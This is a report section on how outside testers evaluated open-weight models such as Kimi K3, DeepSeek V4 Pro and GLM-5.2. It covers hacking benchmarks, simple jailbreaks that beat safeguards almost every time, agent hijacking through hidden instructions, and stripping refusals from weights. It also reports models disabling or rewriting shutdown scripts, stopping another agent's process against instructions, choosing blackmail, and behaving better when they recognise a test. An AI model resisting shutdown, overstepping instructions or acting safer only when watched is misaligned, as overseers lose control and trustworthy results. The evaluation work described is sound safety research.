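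The UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after the model became available online and before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark consists of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns partial credit for each step toward a working attack, such as crashing the program.

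Kimi K3 reached the last milestone, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's 32% score therefore came entirely from partial progress.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network. It reached step 17 on average and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten attempts. No one defends the network, and its builders included a route for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone first gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

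The two institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which made the score less certain than those of other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were released.

The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. In November 2026, the AI safety organization Concordia AI published a broader study of a later version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the study but did not get to review or change it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with practical laboratory problems. In all five areas tested, though,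 its dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading open and closed models.

### How well do the safeguards hold?

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), also from FAR.AI, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three simple attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. Its answers remained almost as capable as usual.

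One of the attacks had already circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Struppek and colleagues could not tell from their tests whether DeepSeek had tried to fix the weakness and failed, or had not tried. DeepSeek could have disclosed this in a safety report.

The testers ran all these tests through DeepSeek's official API, without needing the weights. But public weights make the result more serious, because DeepSeek can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

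CAISI had found a similar weakness in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common attack, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights. But this test used only prompts, so someone with hosted access could have run much the same test.

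GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most of CAISI's 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even under attack. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no stated malicious purpose. Whether that is a failure depends on what Z.ai intended, since security professionals also write exploits to test their own systems. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI supplied information that was otherwise missing.

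CAISI used GLM-5.2's weights to control how it ran the model, but did not test a version with the trained-in refusals removed, the test that most required the weights. It acknowledges that people can remove the refusals, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Judging by the Safety Gap Toolkit's results, removing them could make a large difference. GLM-5.2's refusals protect people mainly from users who don't know how to remove them or don't bother.

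As with gpt-oss and its chat format, the developer's instructions affected the results. For the math tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions for laying out an answer. Without it, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

Concordia AI tried to distinguish the model's own safety from the protection added by guardrails. It tested the later version of V4 Pro through an API, with and without additional guardrails. Under attacks that adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain on biology. Concordia AI found that, with guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but that it broke safety rules much more often without them.

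For an open release, the scores without guardrails matter most. But Concordia AI tested the model only through an API and did not alter the weights, so its "unguarded" model still had the refusals DeepSeek trained into it. Someone who removed those as well might get considerably more help with harmful requests.

### How do the models behave as agents?

An AI agent can read email, run programs and take other actions for its user. Someone can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in a document or message that it will read. In its September 2025 study, CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

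GLM-5.2 was far harder to hijack. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When the center used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. Z.ai had not disclosed how well the model resists hijacking, which a company choosing an open-weight model for an agent would want to know.

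Two groups have tested whether DeepSeek's models resist shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers think the model's drive to finish a task can override caution.

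Fangcun also found that the new model did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including ones that involved blackmail and access to dangerous tools. According to AsiaOne, DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing resources or special access, and the group ran its tests through the public API.

Concordia AI got a similar result with the later V4 Pro, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Two independent groups have now seen DeepSeek models interfere with shutdown, so it is less likely that one badly designed test explains the behavior. The closeness of the 39% and 40% figures is probably a coincidence, because the models and tests were different. Both groups also warn that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

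### Which of these tests needed the weights?

Testers could have made many of these findings with a closed model. Struppek and colleagues, Fangcun and Concordia AI all worked through an API, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. People therefore give open weights some credit that belongs to hosted access. A developer that keeps its weights private but sells access to the model also exposes it to tests like these.

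CAISI used downloaded weights, but it could have answered most of its questions through an API. Using the weights gave it control over the setup and independence from the developer. UK AISI avoided the developers' own services for the open models it tested, which is possible only after the weights are public. Of the tests described here, only those in the Safety Gap Toolkit required researchers to change a model's weights or look inside the model.

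The last column of the table describes only the kind of test, not how convenient or reliable the test would have been with hosted access.

| Tester and model | Access used | Did the test need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues: Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 | Downloaded weights | Yes, to remove the safeguards |
| NICS: DeepSeek's downloadable model | Downloaded weights | Yes, to test the version without online protections |
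| CAISI: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Downloaded weights | No |
| CAISI: Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated; CAISI refers readers to the methods of its DeepSeek study | No |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weights on CAISI's cloud servers | No |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | Weights on CAISI's cloud servers | No, except to test it as a self-hosted model |
| UK AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copies run outside the developers' own services | No |
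| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | Hosted access, before the weights were public | No |
| Struppek and colleagues: DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's official API | No |
| Fangcun AI, as reported by AsiaOne: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek's public API | No |
| Concordia AI: DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | API, in a study that DeepSeek commissioned | No |

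## How soon do outside results arrive, and what do they leave untested?

Outside tests can replace a safety report only if their results arrive while people can still use them (the fourth premise) and cover the models and risks that matter (the third). Outside testers have become much faster. In 2026, government institutes published results on two leading Chinese models about a week after people could first use them. But the quickest results were narrow, and there is no public sign that any of them changed a decision to publish weights.

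### How long did testers take?

The table gives the main dates for five releases. A dash does not mean that nobody tested the model.

| Model | Hosted access began | Developer published weights | First result from CAISI or UK AISI | Independent safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | January 2025 | September 30, 2025 | — |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | — |
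| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | Late April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | May 11, 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | By November 5, 2026 | — | — |

CAISI took about eight months to publish results on R1. The same study covered two newer DeepSeek models, R1-0528 from May and V3.1 from August, so the wait for those was shorter. By then many people had R1, and CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

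CAISI's next test, of Kimi K2 Thinking, went faster. CAISI reused methods from its DeepSeek study and published the results 36 days after the model's release. It needed only about a week for V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in late April 2026. CAISI tested the model that month and published on May 1. It had already chosen its benchmarks, which probably saved time.

But those benchmarks measured only what V4 Pro could do in subjects such as mathematics, software and hacking, not whether it would refuse dangerous requests. Ten days later, Struppek and colleagues reported that simple attacks defeated its safeguards almost every time. Concordia AI's study covered more kinds of risk, but it came out in November, more than six months after the first V4 Pro, and tested a later version of the model.

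Kimi K3 is the only model in the table that a government tested before its weights were public. Moonshot AI made the model available online on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, a week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment that covered only hacking.

A broader audit of K3 followed on August 10, two weeks after Moonshot released the weights on July 27. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined the model's honesty, persuasiveness, dangerous knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Agarwal tested Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and a copy of the published weights that another company hosted without a filter. Only the test of Moonshot's service was possible before the weights were released.

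Some outside results on how well V4 Pro and K3 could hack appeared within about a week of release. Fuller results on how the two models behaved and how well their safeguards held took longer. A developer's safety report can cover all of this on the day of release, although many don't.

Attackers can find a weakness before outside testers report it, even when the report takes only two weeks. Struppek and colleagues estimate that the best of their three attacks on V4 Pro takes about 15 minutes to develop, because it copies a prompt that someone had already posted online. The other two take about 45 minutes and two and a half hours. Anyone who tried the old prompt on the day of release would have known that it worked long before defenders could read about it. DeepSeek could have run the same check before the release in less than an afternoon.

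### Who can act on a result that comes after the weights?

Late results still help many people. A company that planned to build a customer-service agent on V4 Pro could have read the May 11 findings and picked another model or added its own filters. Firms that sell access to open models they host can do the same for all their users. Struppek and colleagues say they report a weakness to the developer if the developer can fix it, and otherwise share it more widely so that businesses, policymakers and researchers can respond.

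Defenders can also act without changing the model. If a company has the kind of small, weakly defended network that K3 could attack, it can improve its defenses, which will help against every copy of the model, including those on attackers' computers. This works best for hacking, where many fixes take days or weeks, and much less well for biology, where defenses take far longer, as Amodei pointed out.

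After a late outside result, the developer can add filters to its own service, train the next model differently and publish corrected weights, which careful users will install. But it can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded or undo the release. Of the four uses of a safety report described earlier, the result can still serve three by informing the public, checking the developer's claims and helping others test the model, but it comes too late to inform the release decision.

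Developers' own results can be late too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' published tests on subjects such as bias and privacy, and found that 13% of them appeared after the model's release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model came out. These later reports tended to be more thorough than those published at release, but Reuel and colleagues consider them less useful because people may already have adopted the model without the information. A developer therefore gains its advantage in timing only if it publishes its results before the release.

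### Does hosting a model first leave time to act?

Defenders of open weights can reply that a developer can first offer the model through its own servers and let outsiders test it there before publishing the weights. If the results are bad, the developer can fix the model or keep the weights private. Moonshot's schedule for K3 left 11 days for this testing and any fixes.

Outsiders used such a window to assess K3, but it is not clear that Moonshot used what they found. The company published the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), the date given by the countdown on its Hugging Face page (Moonshot AI, 2026, *Kimi-K3*). No public account describes a change to the model in response to the assessment.

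The assessment put K3 well below the best closed models at hacking, so Moonshot could reasonably have gone ahead after reading it. But UK AISI and CAISI had also found that the safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting attacks, and they had published nothing about biology. Four days is too short to retrain and retest a model of this size, so if the evaluators had found something alarming, Moonshot would have had to miss a date it had publicly advertised.

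Outsiders who tested K3 before the weights were released also had to work without its technical report, the developer's fullest account of the model, when it would have been most useful to them. Moonshot released the report together with the weights late on July 27, according to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* ("Moonshot AI open-sources the full Kimi K3 stack, electrifies developers worldwide and tops Hugging Face's trending list").

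Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may be a better example. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability by removing hacking data before publishing the weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's explanation of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks "frank" and unusual for a product launch.

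However, the hosted window could not have caused the reduction. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the reduction when it introduced K3.1 Pro on October 24, so the company had made the change before the public could test the model. The July assessment of K3 may have influenced Moonshot, since K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, but AsiaOne mentions only growing fears about AI and hacking. Even if the assessment did play a part, it affected the next release and did not change K3's weights.

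K3.1 Pro also had a gap between its release and the release of its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were on Hugging Face. Outsiders can run many benchmarks through an API, as UK AISI and CAISI did with K3, so Maier went too far in writing during that gap that nobody outside the company could check K3.1 Pro's benchmark scores. Without the weights, however, outsiders can't fine-tune the model or strip out its refusals, and those tests best show what an attacker could do with the weights.

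A developer that wanted outside tests to influence its release decision would have to arrange more than a public preview. It could give selected testers the weights, or a version without refusals, and say in advance which results would make it delay the release. Some developers have done part of this. Thinking Machines Lab gave four organizations early access to Inkling, and OpenAI improved its fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss after outside experts criticized them. In both cases the developer decided who took part and what to do about their findings, so the public depends on the developer to describe what happened. A developer that handles this stage well has more to include in its safety report.

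### Which models and subjects do outsiders cover?

Reuel and colleagues made the largest comparison of what developers and outsiders publish, covering seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labor of people who label data and moderate content. They gathered the reports released with 186 models, along with 183 sources published later. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 came from developers, and 18 were studies in which a developer tested its own models alongside other companies'.

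The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report that did not mention the subject got 0, and a vague statement that the developer had checked for a problem got 1. Concrete results without a clear method got 2. To get 3, a report had to describe its tests well enough for a reader to understand or repeat them. They adjusted the scale for environmental and financial costs to give some credit for details such as the type of chip. Individual researchers assigned the scores, with spot checks but no formal measure of how often they agreed.

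Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders averaged 2.62, but the two averages account for missing reports differently. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that outsiders can take over from developers on these subjects.

Reuel and colleagues scored every developer's release report on all seven subjects, giving a 0 for each one it left out. The 186 reports therefore account for all 1,302 release-time results they count. The outside average covers only published evaluations, so if no outsider ever tested a model for privacy problems, no 0 enters the average. The researchers also mostly limited their search for outside papers to peer-reviewed work, which is more likely to explain its methods. The figures therefore show that outsiders who publish an evaluation usually describe it well, but not that outsiders cover most of what developers leave out.

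The study's breakdown by developer allows a fairer comparison, because it counts a subject as 0 if no outsider tested any of that developer's models on it. The table shows six of the developers, and the last column totals the outside evaluations of each developer's models.

| Developer | Average for its own reports | Average for outside evaluations, with untested subjects as 0 | Number of outside evaluations |
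|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 2.10 | 518 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 2.09 | 430 |
| Google | 1.17 | 2.10 | 216 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.52 | 66 |
| Moonshot AI | 0.25 | 0.98 | 10 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1 |

The gap shrinks, but outsiders still do better than the large developers. G42's own report contains more than the outside results do. Even this comparison overstates what outsiders cover, because one test of one OpenAI model is enough for the subject to count as covered for all 17 OpenAI models in the study.

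Outsiders also concentrate on a few famous models. OpenAI and Meta made 25 of the 186 models but received 948 of the 2,270 outside evaluations, or about 42%. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the popularity of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. They acknowledge that their selection of models favored well-known ones but still find that outsiders neglect whole groups of models, including those for languages with little training data.

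Publishing a model's weights does not seem to bring it more outside evaluation. The study includes 132 open-weight models and 54 closed ones. Outsiders published 1,354 evaluations of the open models and 916 of the closed ones, or about 10 per open model and 17 per closed model. The evaluations were almost equally detailed on average. The counts per model are rough because the researchers counted different sizes and versions of a model separately, and a few very popular closed models raise the closed average. Still, if public weights reliably attracted scrutiny, one would expect the open models to have more evaluations each.

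Outsiders published 123 evaluations of the environmental costs of open models and only nine of closed ones. A likely reason is that people who run a model on their own machines can measure how much electricity it uses. Public weights probably let outsiders learn something about these costs that they couldn't learn through hosted access.

The breakdown shows no outside evaluations of the labor of data workers and moderators, for either open or closed models. Only about 12% of developers' reports mentioned the subject. People can't learn from a model's weights who labeled its training data or what those workers earned. A later version of the study for the machine-learning conference ICML, also called *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, increased the outside sources to 248 and came to the same conclusion.

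Reuel and colleagues measured how much each source disclosed, but didn't judge the quality of its tests. They also left weapons and hacking out of their scores. They read some joint evaluations by developers and groups such as UK AISI, but excluded them from the figures because these evaluations mostly concern subjects like biosecurity. So we can't tell from their results whether outsiders cover the most dangerous abilities better or worse than they cover bias.

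Government tests also seem to cover those abilities unevenly, but in a different way. Governments don't have to choose models by popularity. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking even though people had downloaded it only a tenth as often as R1 a month after each model's release. But governments have published far more about hacking than about biological weapons. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro included general science questions but didn't test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The joint assessment of K3 left biology out altogether, although the hacking results arrived in a week.

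### What stops outsiders from testing more?

The largest open models are expensive to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) ("Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3's weights, and its cost-effectiveness shakes America's closed-model camp"). K3 is 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one data-center chip. CAISI ran V4 Pro partly on Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Just holding K3's weights in memory would take 12 of these chips.

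Testers can avoid this cost by renting access. 李 reports that several cloud companies, including Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, supported K3 on the day its weights came out. Renting can be cheap. UK AISI and CAISI allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to take over their simulated network. At the prices CAISI lists for V4 Pro, that many tokens would cost at most about $350.

Renting a standard hosted copy of K3 mostly gives testers the access they could have had with a closed model. Fine-tuning K3 to remove its safeguards takes considerably more memory than running it, and K3 is about seven times as large as the Llama model that was too big for Dombrowski and colleagues to alter in the usual way. So as open models grow, fewer people can afford the tests that require the weights. A well-funded government institute can still run them, but a university group may have to settle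 for sending prompts.

Outside testers need expertise as well as money. To test a model's hacking skills, someone has to build a simulated network, hide realistic weaknesses in it and work out how to score an attack. Biology is harder still, because far fewer people can design and mark a test like OpenAI's on faulty laboratory protocols than can run a public benchmark. Even on social impacts, where the skills are more common, people whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed complained that there were too few researchers and that new evaluations took a long time to design.

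The shortage is worse outside the richest countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines a joint exercise in which several governments' institutes tested AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated the test material into Kiswahili. Singapore's institute, which led that part of the exercise, ran the tests on its own platform and supplied the scoring framework. The records don't show that Kenya had computing resources of its own or could have started further tests itself. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu, so local experts were most needed for those languages. With public weights, Kenya's institute would have permission to run more tests, but it would still need the computers.

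Secrecy also limits coverage. If testers publish their questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean less. Private tests such as CAISI's PortBench avoid this problem. Dombrowski and colleagues also saw a security risk in publishing a direct test of dangerous knowledge. Both reasons for secrecy are sound, but secrecy prevents other groups from using the best tests on the models that governments don't get to.

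This may also partly explain what happened with K3. UK AISI and CAISI attributed their limited selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup," without giving details. ExploitBench, the one benchmark behind the model's overall score, is public. Perhaps the institutes were unwilling to send private test material to Moonshot's servers. If so, hosting a model before publishing its weights has a built-in weakness, because testers can't safely use their secret tests until they have their own copy of the model, and by then the developer can no longer withhold the weights.

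## How far can outside evaluations be trusted?

The fifth premise is that outsiders' results are reliable. An outside evaluation can arrive early and cover the right risk but still be wrong, and several studies from 2026 show how a test's setup, size or grading can change its conclusion. Most of these errors can also occur in a developer's own tests, but the developer at least knows how its model is supposed to run, while an outsider may have to guess.

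### Testing the service instead of the model

Testing a model through hosted access shows the combined effect of the model and everything the company has put around it. Agarwal, working alone as Anzen Research, audited Kimi K3 and got very different results on Moonshot's own service than on the published weights at another host.

| Measure | Moonshot's service (filter on, reasoning on) | Published weights at another host (no filter, reasoning off) |
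|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Score on a test of honesty under pressure | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused or left unanswered | 70% | 4% |

Chance does not explain the difference in blackmail rates. With 100 runs in each setup, the 95% range is about 1% to 10% for the service and 14% to 31% for the other host, using the lower of two graders' figures for the same runs. But the setup on the other host had no filter, ran on another company's machines and had K3's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so Agarwal can't say which change made K3 behave worse. A third set of runs, on the weights with reasoning on, would have helped separate these causes.

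The filter's effect is clearer on harmless requests. When Agarwal sent K3 harmless questions from a biology test through Moonshot's service, 93.1% of the answers came back empty. A tester could take the empty answers for refusals and conclude that K3 was extremely cautious, or count them as mistakes and conclude that it knew almost no biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 26% on the same test because a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions and these were counted as wrong. It got 65% of the others right.

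Agarwal's audit is an informal source, and its exact figures should be read with some caution. One person did the work, and Moonshot had not replied to the findings when Agarwal published them. The audit is also inconsistent about one result. In the appendix, 22% to 26% is the spread between the two setups, but in the main text both figures are for the second setup. Agarwal published logs of the runs, but not K3's answers to individual questions on the knowledge tests.

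Even when a model's weights are public, its test scores can depend on which service hosts it. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% on a programming test and from 41.5% to 51% on a mathematics competition. The second range is a gap of 9.5 points, but the table's caption gives it as 12.5 and attributes it to faster, compressed versions of the model. A score for "gpt-oss-120b" obtained through one of these services therefore partly reflects the host.

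### How much can a small sample show?

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 did not take full control of the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks and took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. K3 could be considerably more dangerous than either result suggests.

Suppose K3 has the same probability *p* of succeeding at any task of this kind, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all 41 is (1 − *p*)⁴¹. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

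(1 − *p*)⁴¹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

The 95% upper limit is therefore about 7%. It is one-sided because a success rate can't be below zero. A 7% success rate would be very useful to an attacker, who needs only one success. At that rate, someone who tried 50 similar flaws would have about a 97% chance of exploiting at least one.

If K3 succeeds in each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of at most one success in ten attempts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹. A two-sided 95% range leaves 2.5% at each end, so setting this expression to 0.025 gives the upper limit, about 45%. The lower limit is about 0.3%. One success in ten attempts is therefore consistent with K3 taking over such a network almost half the time or almost never.

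The calculations account only for chance. ExploitBench's tasks vary in difficulty and all concern one piece of software, so the 7% limit doesn't apply to other programs. The limit also doesn't account for mistakes in how the tester set up the model.

Small samples can still reveal large differences. The best closed model took over the network in seven of ten attempts. If K3 were equally good, a gap that wide would appear only about 2% of the time. K3 also completed fewer steps on average, 17 compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two institutes therefore had good evidence that K3 was behind, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed.

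They also published error bars, which many testers don't. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on AI benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, *EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but they cost money. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

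### Wrong settings, weak effort and unreliable graders

After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users kept reporting strange benchmark scores. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traced many of them to the wrong decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word. "Temperature" sets how random the choice is, and "top-p" excludes unlikely words. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. People who run the weights themselves have to know to set these values.

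After the settings were fixed, Moonshot tested various hosting companies and still found widespread differences between their results and those from its own API. In response, it built the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of checks and benchmarks that test whether a copy of the model is running correctly. One is a long mathematics test, because shorter tests can miss the damage from compressing a model or from errors in how the software stores earlier parts of a conversation. A full check took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

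Moonshot AI's guide for testers gives a default limit of 32,768 tokens per answer for Kimi K2.6, but the company allowed 98,304 when it ran the verifier's mathematics test. A tester who kept the default could cut off a long solution and mark it wrong. The weights don't include these settings, and Moonshot itself says that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must also be open.

Moonshot sells access to its own host, so it has a commercial reason to make people worry about others. Its guide tells testers to use the official API, and Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also points readers there. But *Token Arena* shows that hosts of OpenAI's model differ too, so the evidence for the problem does not come only from Moonshot.

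Careful testers use what the developer provides. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it followed DeepSeek's recommended settings and then reproduced the company's score on a set of science questions to rule out mistakes. This check is sensible, but it might miss a fault that appears only when the model works as an agent for hours.

Even with the right settings, a model may do badly because the tester didn't try very hard. V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but complied after the institute asked again a few times. A less persistent tester might have recorded those tasks as failures. Agarwal sent K3 single messages with default settings and no tools, which is better evidence of how the model responds to ordinary users than of what a determined attacker could get from it. Too little effort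 makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so a reassuring result needs more evidence that the tester tried hard than an alarming one does.

The grader can also be wrong. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests and compared the original wording with four changes of framing, such as telling the model that the situation was real. How often the model complied changed by a statistically significant amount in only one of the 140 comparisons when software graded the answers by looking for keywords, but in 21 when a language model graded them.

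Language models also make mistakes as graders. Agarwal read 100 of K3's transcripts and judged that K3 had recognized the test in all of them. One AI grader agreed on 93 and the other on 73. Agarwal attributes the misses to the graders seeing only part of the longer transcripts.

### Do models behave differently when they recognize a test?

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a large, well-run evaluation will overstate its safety. With open weights, researchers can look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, which they can't do through hosted access.

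Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal differences between testing and real use in six models of 7 billion to 49 billion weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction from "real use" to "test," then measured where other prompts fell along it. In every model, at least one layer separated questions from an honesty test from real users' conversations clearly better than chance. Some of this may reflect style, because test questions don't read much like ordinary chat.

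At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model recognized a test, and the internal signal poorly predicted which answers would. If that signal does measure recognition, a tester who reads only the output could miss most of it.

Heidari and colleagues also shifted the signal toward "test" in four of the models. Three of them then talked about tests more, so the signal can affect what a model writes. Ideally, a tester could shift it the other way to see how a model behaves when it treats the situation as real. Doing so did not reliably reduce the models' remarks about tests, but there were few to begin with.

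It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes the behavior that safety tests measure. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bharadwaj describes work by the AI company Goodfire and UK AISI in which newer open-weight models more often mentioned that they were being tested and looked safer as a result. Across the 35 models that Nayan and colleagues tested, average compliance with harmful requests was 18% with the original wording, 13% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12% when the prompt described the situation as real. Compliance fell in both cases, so these models may have been reacting to any hint that their answer mattered.

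A well-known test is easy to rerun, but a model trained later may recognize it. On the copy without a filter, K3 mentioned a test in 91% of the blackmail runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. In a murder scenario, it mentioned a test in 98% of runs and never did anything harmful. In many of the transcripts that Agarwal read, K3 named the research project behind the scenarios or the company that ran it, Anthropic, presumably because it had learned about them from public text. Most open-weight models seem to mention testing less often than K3. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no mention of testing by most of the models it covers in similar scenarios, and finds that awareness depends partly on how plausible the task is.

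Developers face the same difficulty, and they can't solve it by hiring an outside evaluator. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the test results unreliable.

### Who runs the tests, and what do they stand to gain?

Security companies are among the most active testers of open-weight models, and many of them also sell protection. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud published a study it had commissioned from one of them, Superagent. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares these three open-weight models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On standard benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra came within two points of Claude. Superagent then used an AI agent to invent attacks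 and adapt them to each model. It confirmed 6 of 60 attacks as successful on Claude, 27 of 64 on Kimi, 31 of 63 on Nemotron and 40 of 63 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In its study, Superagent attributes most of the gap to guardrails around Claude. It advises companies to add a guardrail built for their particular model, warning that a generic one is probably not enough. Superagent sells guardrails, so it stands to gain from this advice. It did not test the advice, because it never ran the open models with guardrails added, and it acknowledges that its explanation for the gap is an interpretation.

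An evaluation's results also depend on what it counts as a successful attack. In one example, the operator told V4 Pro never to reveal a password "in your final answer." The model kept it out of the answer but repeated it in its reasoning, which the API also returned. Superagent counted this as a failure, as would a company that shows or stores the reasoning, but the model had done exactly what the instruction said.

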